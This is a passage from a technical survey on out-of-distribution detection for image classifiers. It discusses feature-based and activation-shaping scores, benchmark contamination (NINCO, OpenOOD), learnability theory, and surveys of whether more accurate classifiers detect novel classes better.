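Other detectors look at the features h(x) that the network computes just before its last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from a class relative to the usual spread of the features. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class:

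M(x) = max over c of −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 25 and 1 among dogs of the same breed. A photo that differs from the breed's mean only on the first feature, by 5 units, has a squared distance of 25/25 = 1. If it differs by 5 units only on the second feature, the squared distance is 25/1 = 25, which is much stronger evidence that the photo shows something else.

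The nearest-neighbour score requires no assumption about the shape of each class. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it as the distance from the image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image. With k above 1, a single odd training photo can't make a novel image look familiar. The detector has to store features from the training set and search them for every new image, which takes memory and time.

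Activation shaping changes the features and then computes the logits and a score, usually the energy score, from the changed version. There are three well-known variants:

- ReAct caps each feature at a constant c, so that h_i becomes min(h_i, c). With c = 3, the features 1, 2 and 9 become 1, 2 and 3. Novel images sometimes activate a few features very strongly, and the cap limits how far those can raise a logit.
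- ASH sets most of the weaker features to zero and, in a common version, enlarges the rest.
- SCALE keeps every feature but multiplies them all by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. Images that activate many features fairly evenly get a bigger boost, and the method relies on familiar images doing this more than novel ones.

A developer can still take the label from the unchanged features, so none of this needs to affect accuracy.

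### Choosing the novel images

A detector can look good because the novel images are too easy. ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, avoids this by keeping only images that belong to none of the thousand ImageNet classes but that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of them with high confidence. Like ImageNet-A, it is therefore biased towards images that are hard for that network.

Vaze and colleagues had a different objection, that a detector could pass one popular test by picking up low-level differences between the images. In that test, a network learns airplanes, cars, ships and trucks and must then reject classes such as bees, porcupines and babies. For their Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), they chose novel classes by meaning. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. For every candidate class, they added up the steps through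 the tree to all thousand familiar classes. They put 1,000 classes with low totals in a "hard" set and 1,000 with high totals in an "easy" one. For birds, they could measure similarity directly, because each photo came with labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast.

The novel classes' similarity to the training classes affected detection far more than their number did. On ImageNet, the MLS had an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard one. Increasing the number of randomly chosen novel classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by only about 0.6 points.

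Three other sets are widely used. The iNaturalist set has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species missing from ImageNet, so it tests detectors on detailed natural photos instead of tiny pictures. Textures has 5,640 images of 47 patterns, such as stripes, and tests whether a detector rejects images of surfaces rather than objects. OpenImage-O has 17,632 varied images that people judged to be outside the ImageNet classes, so it doesn't depend on a few narrow categories.

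Many supposedly novel images turn out to contain familiar objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets:

| Test set | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| SSB, easy | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a supposedly novel class overlaps with a familiar one, as "rainbow lorikeet" does with "lorikeet". In other cases, an image of a novel class also contains a familiar object, such as the plate beside a table knife or the zebra in a photo of stripes.

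Contamination on this scale limits how well any detector can score. Suppose a share c of the "novel" images are actually familiar and score like any other familiar image. Even a detector that separates the rest perfectly will rank these familiar ones correctly against the in-distribution images only half the time, so its AUROC is 1 − c/2. For the hard SSB set, the best possible AUROC is therefore 79%, and the best possible FPR95 is about 40%.

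It also penalises better classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photo of a flying fox, a novel animal, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which was scored as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was scored as correctly rejecting the photo. This kind of effect could hide a real link between accuracy and detection in any survey that uses these sets.

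Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to fix this problem. They checked every image by hand, using a classifier's top five predictions as a reminder of the thousand ImageNet classes, and removed doubtful cases. That left 5,879 images in 64 classes. Their best detector, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, often classifying them as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The 64 classes aren't a random sample of the novel classes a classifier might be given, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class as well as the average.

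They also tried images that any detector should reject, such as plain black, white or grey rectangles. With another network, a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score accepted all of them, while the MSP rejected them all. A camera with its lens cap on could produce a black image, so good results on photographs of novel objects are not enough to show that a detector is reliable.

### The standard test and its results

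Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, set out to make results comparable by fixing the datasets and the rules for tuning. In their ImageNet test, the familiar images are 45,000 of the 50,000 ordinary validation photographs. The near-OOD group consists of NINCO and 980 classes of the hard SSB set, and the far-OOD group of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Developers can tune a detector on the other 5,000 validation photographs and on 1,763 OpenImage-O images that the test leaves out. (A full-spectrum version adds altered images of familiar classes.)

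Zhang and colleagues sorted the novel datasets for CIFAR-10 into near and far by what the images show. They found this too ambiguous for ImageNet's thousand varied classes, so they sorted the novel datasets there by how well existing detectors did. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet by definition.

The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for each group. All the scores come from networks trained in the standard way, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

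| Score | Uses | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | outputs | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| MLS | outputs | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | outputs | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | features | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | features | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | features, then outputs | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
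| ASH | features, then outputs | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. All seven ImageNet results come from one classifier with 76.2% accuracy, yet its near-OOD AUROC ranges from 55% to 78% depending on the score. Saying that a classifier is "good at detection" therefore means little unless one also names the score. The best near-OOD figures are also closer to the highest achievable value than they look. Removing 20 of the 1,000 SSB classes can't have removed most of the contamination, so even a perfect detector would average a near-OOD AUROC of only about 90%.

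The ranking changes again with other networks. ASH and ReAct do much worse on vision transformers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to most detectors having been designed around networks like ResNet. Small changes to a score can also matter a great deal. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) rescales every feature vector to length 1 before measuring the distance. This consistently improved the Mahalanobis score across a range of modern ImageNet classifiers and put it ahead of the nearest-neighbour score.

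### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

Some detectors learn from examples of novel images. Lee and colleagues, for instance, combined Mahalanobis scores from several layers of a network and fitted the weight of each layer on validation images. Researchers usually test such a detector on other images from the same novel dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, found that detectors can pass this test when they have only learnt to recognise the dataset.

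If the novel examples are all photographs of plants, a detector could learn to label anything resembling a daisy as novel. It would do just as well on further photographs from the same collection, but it would not help detect textures or house numbers.

To measure the effect, Lee and Kang fitted some detectors on half of a novel dataset and tested them on the other half. They fitted others only on novel datasets different from the test dataset. They did this with 11 ImageNet classifiers and six kinds of network trained on CIFAR-100. The figures are average AUROCs in percent.

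| Detector | ImageNet, dataset seen | ImageNet, dataset unseen | CIFAR-100, dataset seen | CIFAR-100, dataset unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear rule on 13 summary measures | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear rule on all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, fitting a rule to all the features seems to gain almost 10 points, but only about a quarter of that gain remains on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of nearly 14 points becomes a loss of 6.

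To find the cause, Lee and Kang fitted two rules to an image's distances to all the familiar classes. The first rule received the distances in a fixed order, so it could learn which classes the novel images resembled. The second received them sorted by size, which removed that information. On ImageNet, the gap between seen and unseen datasets was 8.3 points for the first rule and 3.1 for the second.

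For a linear rule, they also derive a formula for the gap, measured in standard deviations:

gap = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

Here Δ is the vector in feature space from the centre of the familiar images to the centre of the test dataset, and θ is the angle between Δ and the average vector for the other novel datasets. If all the novel datasets lie in the same direction, θ is 0 and the full separation remains. At 60 degrees, the separation falls by half. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the gaps that Lee and Kang measured on ImageNet.

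This problem doesn't affect OpenOOD's results for the MSP, MLS and energy score, which aren't trained or tuned on novel images. Lee and Kang also found practically no inflation when they tuned a single constant on the separate validation dataset, as OpenOOD does to set ReAct's cap, for example. The same probably holds for ReAct, but they tested only one such constant, in a Mahalanobis-type score.

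### Why accuracy and AUROC are not interchangeable

| | In-distribution robustness | Detection of novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Familiar classes in difficult conditions | Ordinary images of familiar classes, plus novel classes |
| Label needed for each image | Its correct class | Familiar or novel |
| Success | The correct class gets the highest output | Familiar images score higher than novel ones |
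| Usual measure | Accuracy or mCE | AUROC or FPR95 |
| Result of guessing, with 1,000 classes | 0.1% accuracy | 50% AUROC |

The ResNet-50 in the OpenOOD test has a clean accuracy of 76.2% and, with the MSP, a near-OOD AUROC of 76.0%. The two figures are similar by coincidence. The accuracy means that the model labels about three in four familiar photographs correctly, out of a thousand possible labels. The AUROC means that a random familiar photograph scores higher than a random novel one about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance.

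Accuracy depends on how the classes rank within each image, and AUROC on how different images rank against each other, so either can change without the other. Adding 100 to every logit of each familiar image changes none of the predicted labels, but the MLS then separates familiar from novel images almost perfectly. Shuffling the class names so that none keeps its own output lowers accuracy from 76% to at most 24%, but leaves every MSP, MLS and energy score, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. If more accurate or more robust classifiers turn out to be better detectors, the reason must lie in how networks learn, because the definitions allow any combination of accuracy and AUROC.

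## Theoretical reasons for a link and against one

A dog-breed classifier's training set contains no foxes, so any theory that connects its accuracy on dogs with its rejection of foxes must explain how training on dogs affects its output on foxes. Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors and offered an explanation based on calibration.

### The argument from calibration

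A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate. For example, it correctly labels 80% of the photos to which it gives a top probability of 80%. Ordinary training encourages calibration. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose that 80% of the dogs in a batch of photos are huskies and 20% are malamutes, and the photos are too blurry to tell them apart. A classifier that gives "husky" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50. An overconfident classifier that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 0.93. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that the true probabilities always give the lowest average loss.

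With unlimited training data, a classifier that minimises such a loss is perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues assume that a classifier with fewer test errors is closer to perfect calibration. If low confidence is used to detect novel classes, more accurate classifiers should therefore detect them better. They offer this as a reason to expect the link, not as a proof.

The argument has a gap in its last step. The definition of calibration, P(ŷ = y | confidence = p) = p, compares the predicted label ŷ with a correct label y from the list of known classes, and a fox has no such label. Unlimited photos of dogs would determine the right confidence for every kind of dog photo, but not for photos of foxes. Counting every answer for a fox as wrong would extend the definition to foxes, but it doesn't help. The right confidence would then be zero, and with three breeds the top softmax probability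 can't fall below one third.

Good calibration on dogs also doesn't guarantee good detection. If three breeds are equally common, a classifier that always gives each a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated, but its MSP has an AUROC of 50%. Correcting a classifier's overconfidence doesn't change the AUROC if the correction keeps the images' top probabilities in the same order.

Higher accuracy can also improve detection in a simpler way. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data. These classifiers had low confidence on 93.2% of the familiar pictures they got wrong, and the scores of those pictures fell in the same range as those of novel pictures. A more accurate classifier makes fewer such mistakes, so its AUROC should be higher if the scores of novel pictures don't change.

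The argument depends mostly on that proviso, because training that raises confidence on dogs may also raise it on foxes. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for novel classes so similar to the training classes that classifiers confidently confuse the two.

### Two classifiers that differ only on novel pictures

A simple example shows how little the results on familiar classes can guarantee. Let F be the set of pictures of familiar classes that any robustness test might use, whether clean, blurred, sketched or altered by an attacker. Let N be the set of novel pictures, and suppose that F and N do not overlap. Consider a three-breed classifier whose logits on F all lie between 0 and 10, where the largest logit for each picture is at least 2 and never tied.

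Let A and B be classifiers that give the same outputs as this one on F. For every picture in N, A outputs the logits 0, 0 and 0, while B outputs 20, 0 and 0.

| Score | Any picture in F, A or B | Fox, classifier A | Fox, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | above 0.3333 and below 0.99992 | 0.3333 | above 0.99999999 |
| MLS | 2 to 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Energy | above 2 and below 11.1 | 1.1 | 20 |

With A, every dog outscores every fox, so the AUROC is 100% for all three scores. With B, the order is reversed and the AUROC is 0%. Yet A and B have the same training loss, clean accuracy, mCE, accuracy on sketches, adversarial robustness and calibration, so no test that uses only familiar classes could distinguish A from B.

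Neither classifier needs to be very unusual. If there is a gap between F and N, a continuous function can change from one set of outputs to the other inside the gap, and a large enough network can approximate that function. If F and N overlap, this constrains the two classifiers a little. In fog so thick that a dog photo and a fox photo come out identical, A and B must each give the two photos the same score, but nobody could classify those photos.

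The construction proves that robustness doesn't imply detection, but it doesn't show that training would produce B. The two could therefore still be linked by how real networks generalise beyond their training images.

### When detection is learnable at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied which assumptions about the pictures would let a learner avoid B. They used PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory, the standard mathematical account of when learning from samples succeeds. Their learner receives n labelled familiar pictures and no novel ones, and outputs a rule that either names a picture's class or rejects the picture. They fix a collection of possible situations, each with a familiar distribution and a novel one. Detection is learnable if, as n grows, a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible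 with the rules available to it, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

If the collection contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable with any non-trivial class of rules, because in some situations the two kinds of image overlap. Suppose 20% of dog photos and 20% of fox photos show only the same patch of red fur, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If a share α of uploads are foxes, a rule that accepts the fur photos has an error of 0.2α, and one that rejects them has an error of 0.2(1 − α). When 90% of uploads are foxes, those errors are 18% and 2%. When 10% are foxes, they are 2% and 18%. Photos of dogs contain no information about α, so training on them can't determine which rule is better.

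Fang and colleagues express this as a linear condition that any learnable problem must satisfy:

lowest R_α = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

Here R_in is the error on familiar pictures, R_out is the error on novel ones, and R_α is their weighted average. In the fur example, one rule classifies every dog correctly and another rejects every fox, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side reaches 10% when α is one half.

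Fang and colleagues prove that even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable for a class of rules with finite VC dimension, which limits how complicated the rules can be. The proof also requires that the rules can accept infinitely many inputs and that at least one rule rejects each input. Finite VC dimension normally guarantees that classification is learnable, so a class of networks can be good enough for naming dogs without any guarantee that it can learn to reject foxes.

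For fully connected networks, and for thresholds on the MSP or energy score, they find that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, a suitable architecture makes detection learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the guarantee has little practical value because the number of possible pictures is so large. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows 256³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with about 7,400 digits. A learner could satisfy the guarantee by accepting only pictures identical to ones in its training set, but it would then accept every possible dog photo only after seeing them all in training.

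Distance is a more useful assumption. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds with enough data if every novel picture lies more than a fixed distance τ from every familiar one, the input space is compact, and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. They use this distance condition to formalise far-OOD detection. They suspect that familiar and novel pictures overlap in some near-OOD problems, and they leave open when those problems are solvable. For a finite number of familiar distributions in a bounded input space, they give an exact requirement, which they call compatibility. A single rule must be close to optimal on the familiar pictures and on every novel distribution that might accompany them.

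Fang's group had conjectured that if a perfect rule exists, limiting the complexity of the class of rules is enough to make out-of-distribution detection learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this with a very simple class of rules, each of which accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. However many familiar numbers the learner receives, it can conclude only that the exception is not among them. They also prove that, for non-overlapping distributions in general, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are novel. This bound is 25% when half the inputs are novel.

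They are more optimistic about problems with some structure. They let the amount of data required vary between situations, whereas Fang's definition requires a single rate for all of them. A known separation τ is then enough by itself, because the learner can safely accept everything within τ of a training picture. Close but non-overlapping classes are also manageable if the density of familiar pictures changes gradually, because it must then fall to zero before the novel region begins, leaving few familiar pictures near the boundary.

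Since most benchmarks report AUROC, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory to it. AUROC doesn't depend on α, but the impossibility results largely survive. With non-overlapping distributions and finitely many inputs, detection is learnable exactly when the available scores include, for every situation, one that ranks all familiar pictures above all novel ones. (This assumes that for any single input, some available score ranks it last.)

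These conditions concern overlap, distance, smoothness and the richness of the available rules, and none of them involves robustness to blur. Network size comes closest to being a common cause. Fang and colleagues find that larger architectures are more likely to make detection learnable, and larger networks are often more accurate too. The theorems are also worst-case results. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst cases lack.

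### Features that help with both tasks

The most plausible reason for a link is that both tasks use the same features. Suppose a classifier's logit for Shiba Inu adds 2 for each of four features: pointed ears, a red coat, a curled tail and a blunt muzzle. A Shiba Inu gets 8, and a fox, with only the ears and the coat, gets 4. A classifier that has learnt only the ears and the coat gives both 4. If the list of breeds also includes a red dog with pointed ears and a straight tail, the classifier has to learn about tails to tell the two breeds apart, and this also lowers the fox's score relative to the Shiba Inu's.

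In this example, the fox scores low because familiar features are missing. The classifier has no feature for a bushy tail or any other sign of a fox. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that detectors built on learnt features generally respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The hypothesis fits Vaze and colleagues' observation that novel pictures produce smaller feature magnitudes.

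If the hypothesis is right, a detector should mistake a Shiba Inu half hidden behind a sofa for something novel, because fewer of the dog's features are visible. It should also miss a fox next to a Shiba Inu, because the photo scores as high as one of the dog alone.

It also suggests that robustness to blur may help less than hoped. Training that lets the classifier find the tail and muzzle in a blurred photo might raise a blurred Shiba Inu's score from 4 to 8, which would separate it from the fox. But the usual detection test compares foxes with sharp photos of dogs, which already scored 8, so the AUROC would improve only if the test also included blurred dogs.

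Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, accept that most detectors rely on familiarity and argue that this makes them miss objects whose distinguishing features the network doesn't represent. They add a second score for the part of a picture that the network leaves unexplained. This score requires a B-cos network, which is designed so that its computation for a given picture reduces to one linear transformation. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between that transformation and the picture.

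On a test of separating CIFAR-10 classes from the most similar CIFAR-100 classes, the combined score reached an AUROC of 91.1%, compared with 89.4% for the best earlier method. Across all eight tests, the gain over that method averages only about 0.7 points, so familiarity seems to account for most of the performance. The tests use one normal class at a time, with separate outliers for training, so the figures may not carry over to a classifier with many classes. Sivaprasad and Fritz also cite evidence that more expressive features can make a detector less sensitive to anomalies, so better features may help detection only up to a point.

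### Horses, zebras and invariance

Another way to make a classifier robust is to train it to ignore whatever a corruption changes. Suppose two classifiers distinguish horses from cows, and an image has two features, where s measures how horse-like the outline is and t measures how strong the fine pattern on the coat is. A clean horse has s = 1 and t = 0, noise raises t to 0.8, and a zebra has s = 1 and t = 1. Suppose also that the cow logit is 3 for all three pictures. One classifier computes its horse logit as 5s − 3t, and the other, trained to ignore texture, computes it as 5s.

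| Classifier | Clean horse | Noisy horse | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses texture | "horse", MLS 5 | "cow", MLS 3 | "cow", MLS 3 |
| Ignores texture | "horse", MLS 5 | "horse", MLS 5 | "horse", MLS 5 |

The classifier that ignores texture is more robust, since it still recognises the noisy horse, but it can't distinguish a zebra from a horse. The other classifier mislabels the noisy horse but gives the zebra a lower score than a clean horse. In general, if a network computes the same features for a picture x and its altered version T(x), every score based on those features is also the same. If T(x) belongs to a novel class, no post-hoc detector that uses those features can distinguish it from x.

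Invariance does not harm out-of-distribution detection if the network ignores only differences that never separate a familiar class from a novel one. Noise is random and stripes are regular, so a network could learn to ignore noise and still detect the stripes that distinguish a zebra from a horse. But training only on horses and cows does not encourage the network to detect stripes.

Li and colleagues make a related point about covariate shift. Designers build networks and choose image alterations for training so that predictions stay the same under harmless changes, so the predictions are a poor signal that such a change has occurred. This objection applies to detecting a noisy image of a horse, but it extends to the zebra only if the network treats stripes as a harmless change.

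Limited invariance can even be useful for detection. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) describes a detector that compares a classifier's outputs for a picture and for transformed copies of it. To train the detector, the researchers withheld some familiar classes from a second classifier to stand in for novel ones. The detector depends on outputs changing differently for familiar and novel pictures, so it could not tell them apart if the classifier were equally stable on both. The tests also counted misclassified familiar pictures as novel, so good results may partly come from detecting ordinary mistakes.

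### Scores that measure something else

Even a network with all the right features needs a score that uses them. Li and colleagues argue that the common scores measure the wrong quantity. Detection calls for the probability that a picture came from a different distribution, but feature-based scores measure how far the picture lies from the training pictures, and logit-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label applies.

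To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear "oracle" on features of both familiar pictures and the novel ones, which a real detector would not have during training. Even with a very large encoder, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible. That is too strong, because a non-linear rule might separate pictures that a linear one can't.

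Their evidence on unused information is more persuasive. For four ImageNet classifiers, they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated the familiar pictures from a particular set of novel ones. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. With one of the classifiers, a small vision transformer, they also tried the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD on photographs of textures and plants, and detection got worse. A developer who doesn't know what the novel pictures will look like can't tell which directions to keep. A more accurate network could therefore have better features for detection without a better AUROC.

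They also show that a better model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel inputs come from one with mean 2 and the same variance. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly gives the highest density to numbers near 0, and using that density as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, because smaller numbers then score higher. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The more they degraded a statistical model of the familiar features, by replacing the measured covariances with a generic matrix, the better it detected novel pictures.

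They also argue that some detectors use uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks towards zero as familiar data accumulate, even though novel classes remain just as possible. This bears directly on calibration because the calibration argument relies on the same limit of unlimited familiar data.

Some apparent failures come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark that included one of the training classes among its "novel" images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper describes its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, because both measured a gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors, but on different sets of tests.

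Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes and using larger models and datasets generally improve detection, because networks then learn more of the features that distinguish novel images. On difficult near-OOD tests, however, they found that this improvement was extremely slow.

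## Surveys of existing models

Developers have published hundreds of trained classifiers, so researchers can look for a link between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection without training their own. They usually summarise the link with one of two correlations, both of which range from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well the ranking of models by accuracy agrees with their ranking by detection performance.

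### Clean accuracy and detection

Vaze and colleagues first trained small networks on some of a dataset's classes and tested whether they could reject images from the rest. On CIFAR-10, for example, a network learnt six classes and had to reject the other four. They did the same with handwritten digits and house numbers. In the hardest test, a network learnt 20 classes from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and had to reject 180 others. Across all these datasets and three training methods, the Pearson correlation between accuracy on the learnt classes and AUROC for detecting the others was 0.95.

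That figure probably overstates the link between accuracy and detection, because each point combines a training method with a dataset. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unfamiliar digits, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. Accuracy and detection would therefore be correlated across the points even if the more accurate method were no better at detection on any single dataset.

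Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using only TinyImageNet. They gradually improved the training of one small network with longer training, stronger data augmentation and finally an ensemble of five networks. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 85.3% and AUROC from 68.9% to 84.0%, and the correlation between the two was 0.93. Many earlier papers had compared their detectors with a baseline AUROC of 57.7% from a network trained for only 30 epochs, so some of the progress they reported was over a badly trained classifier.

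Accuracy and AUROC did not rise in proportion, though. An early switch to longer training with a better learning-rate schedule added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC, while a later change added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 of AUROC. The relation needn't be linear, but a sevenfold difference in the ratio of the two gains suggests that some changes improve detection other than by raising accuracy.

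Vaze and colleagues tracked a CIFAR-10 network through training and found a possible link between accuracy and the detection of novel classes. The feature vectors of known and unknown classes had similar lengths at first, but those of known classes then grew much longer. A network can reduce its training loss by lengthening the features of pictures it already labels correctly. Long features raise the loss on pictures it classifies with uncertainty, so training keeps those features short. If novel pictures resemble the uncertain ones, longer training should both improve accuracy and widen the gap in maximum logit score (MLS) between known and novel classes.

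They then tested published ImageNet classifiers of several designs on the easy and hard novel classes of their Semantic Shift Benchmark. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones, so a linear fit on accuracy accounts for about 77% and 40% of the variation in AUROC.

Within the ResNet family, the correlations between accuracy and AUROC were 0.99 and 1.00. The correlation was 0.97 for four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10. These networks share a basic design and differ mainly in size, so the near-perfect correlation could mean that accuracy helps detection or that a larger network is better at both. Vaze and colleagues noticed that the trend on the small benchmarks became less clear at very high accuracy. They couldn't tell whether the link weakens there or whether AUROC has too little room to rise.

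### Novel classes that the network has already seen

The vision transformer that deviated from the ImageNet trend had an advantage because its developers pretrained it on ImageNet-21K, the full database of about 21,000 classes, before fine-tuning it on the standard 1,000. Vaze and colleagues drew their novel classes from a cleaned version of the same database.

To see why such pretraining helps, suppose the developer of the dog-breed site starts with a network trained to classify thousands of animals, including foxes. It has probably learnt to detect a fox's bushy tail. The developer replaces its last layer with one for dog breeds and trains it a little further. This leaves many of the earlier features in place, so the network can already distinguish a fox from a dog, even though foxes still count as novel for the site.

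Pretraining on images of foxes can help a classifier detect them as out-of-distribution, which is a real benefit if a site's users upload foxes. But the resulting AUROC doesn't show how the classifier will handle an animal that was missing from both pretraining and fine-tuning. This exposure also distorts surveys, because pretraining on a larger dataset often raises accuracy as well. The accurate models may then look like good detectors partly because their pretraining data included the classes used to test detection.

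### A survey of 525 classifiers

The largest of these surveys, *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), tested 525 published ImageNet classifiers, mainly with the MSP. It was designed to avoid ImageNet-O's bias against ResNet-50, which did worse on that set than every other model in the survey.

They solved this by building a separate test for each model. They took classes from ImageNet-21K and removed those that overlapped with the thousand familiar classes, such as "bear", which includes the familiar "brown bear". For each remaining class, they averaged the model's confidence over 150 pictures. They sorted the classes by this average and formed 11 groups of a thousand classes each, from level 0, where the model was least confident, to level 10, where it was most confident. They then measured AUROC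 on 50 other pictures from each class.

At level 10, detection was close to chance for every model. One of the hardest classes was the viceroy butterfly, which differs from the monarch by a black line across its hindwing. Every model labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Most other classes were hard for some models and easy for others.

Each model is tested on different novel classes, so it isn't obvious that their scores are comparable. Galil and colleagues argue that they are at the hardest level. Suppose model A does better on its own hardest classes than model B does on B's hardest classes. A must do at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own, so A also beats B there. This assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence are the ones with the lowest AUROC, which is likely but not guaranteed. A similar argument in reverse applies to level 0, the easiest,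 but neither argument applies to the nine levels in between.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.65. Galil and colleagues also measured the probability that each model gives a correct prediction a higher confidence score than a wrong one. The table gives the range of correlations with detection across difficulty levels.

| Measure on familiar classes | All 525 models | Most accurate fifth |
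|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.60 to 0.73 (levels 0 to 8) | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Ranking of own errors | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

Some of the drop in the first row is expected, because a correlation usually shrinks when the models differ less in accuracy. But a developer choosing among the best available models is comparing models within this narrow range of accuracy, and there the ranking of errors is a better guide than accuracy. It is also easy to measure, since it needs no novel pictures.

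However, measuring how well a model ranks its errors isn't a reliable substitute for testing detection. The survey included versions of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned pictures and classifies a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class. The best version, scored by the similarity between picture and text, detected novel classes better than 96% of the other models, but CLIP ranked its errors worse than other models did. Applying softmax or adding a trained linear classifier improved the ranking of errors but made detection mediocre.

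CLIP's advantage also disappeared on the hardest classes, where its best version fell below the median. Galil and colleagues suspect that the text is the cause, because names such as "viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" share a word. More generally, the models' ranking changed with difficulty. Its correlation with the ranking at level 0 was 0.85 at level 5 but only 0.38 at level 10.

Replacing the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with the maximum logit score (MLS) made detection worse for most models but much better for vision transformers. The correlation of 0.65 therefore applies to classifiers used with the MSP and could differ with another score.

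To look for causes, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models whose design and training differed in only one respect. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate the output probabilities of another network (the teacher), gave the largest improvement at most levels above 3. They don't know why it helps. The teacher may have trained on more data and passed on some of what it learnt, so even a matched pair could differ in more than the training method.

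At levels 0 to 3, pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more than distillation. Leakage matters most for this result because the survey's novel classes also came from ImageNet-21K, so the pretrained models may have already seen them. Leakage may also have affected the finding that a group of vision transformers outperformed all other models, because ImageNet-21K pretraining is common among them.

### A reversal on large datasets

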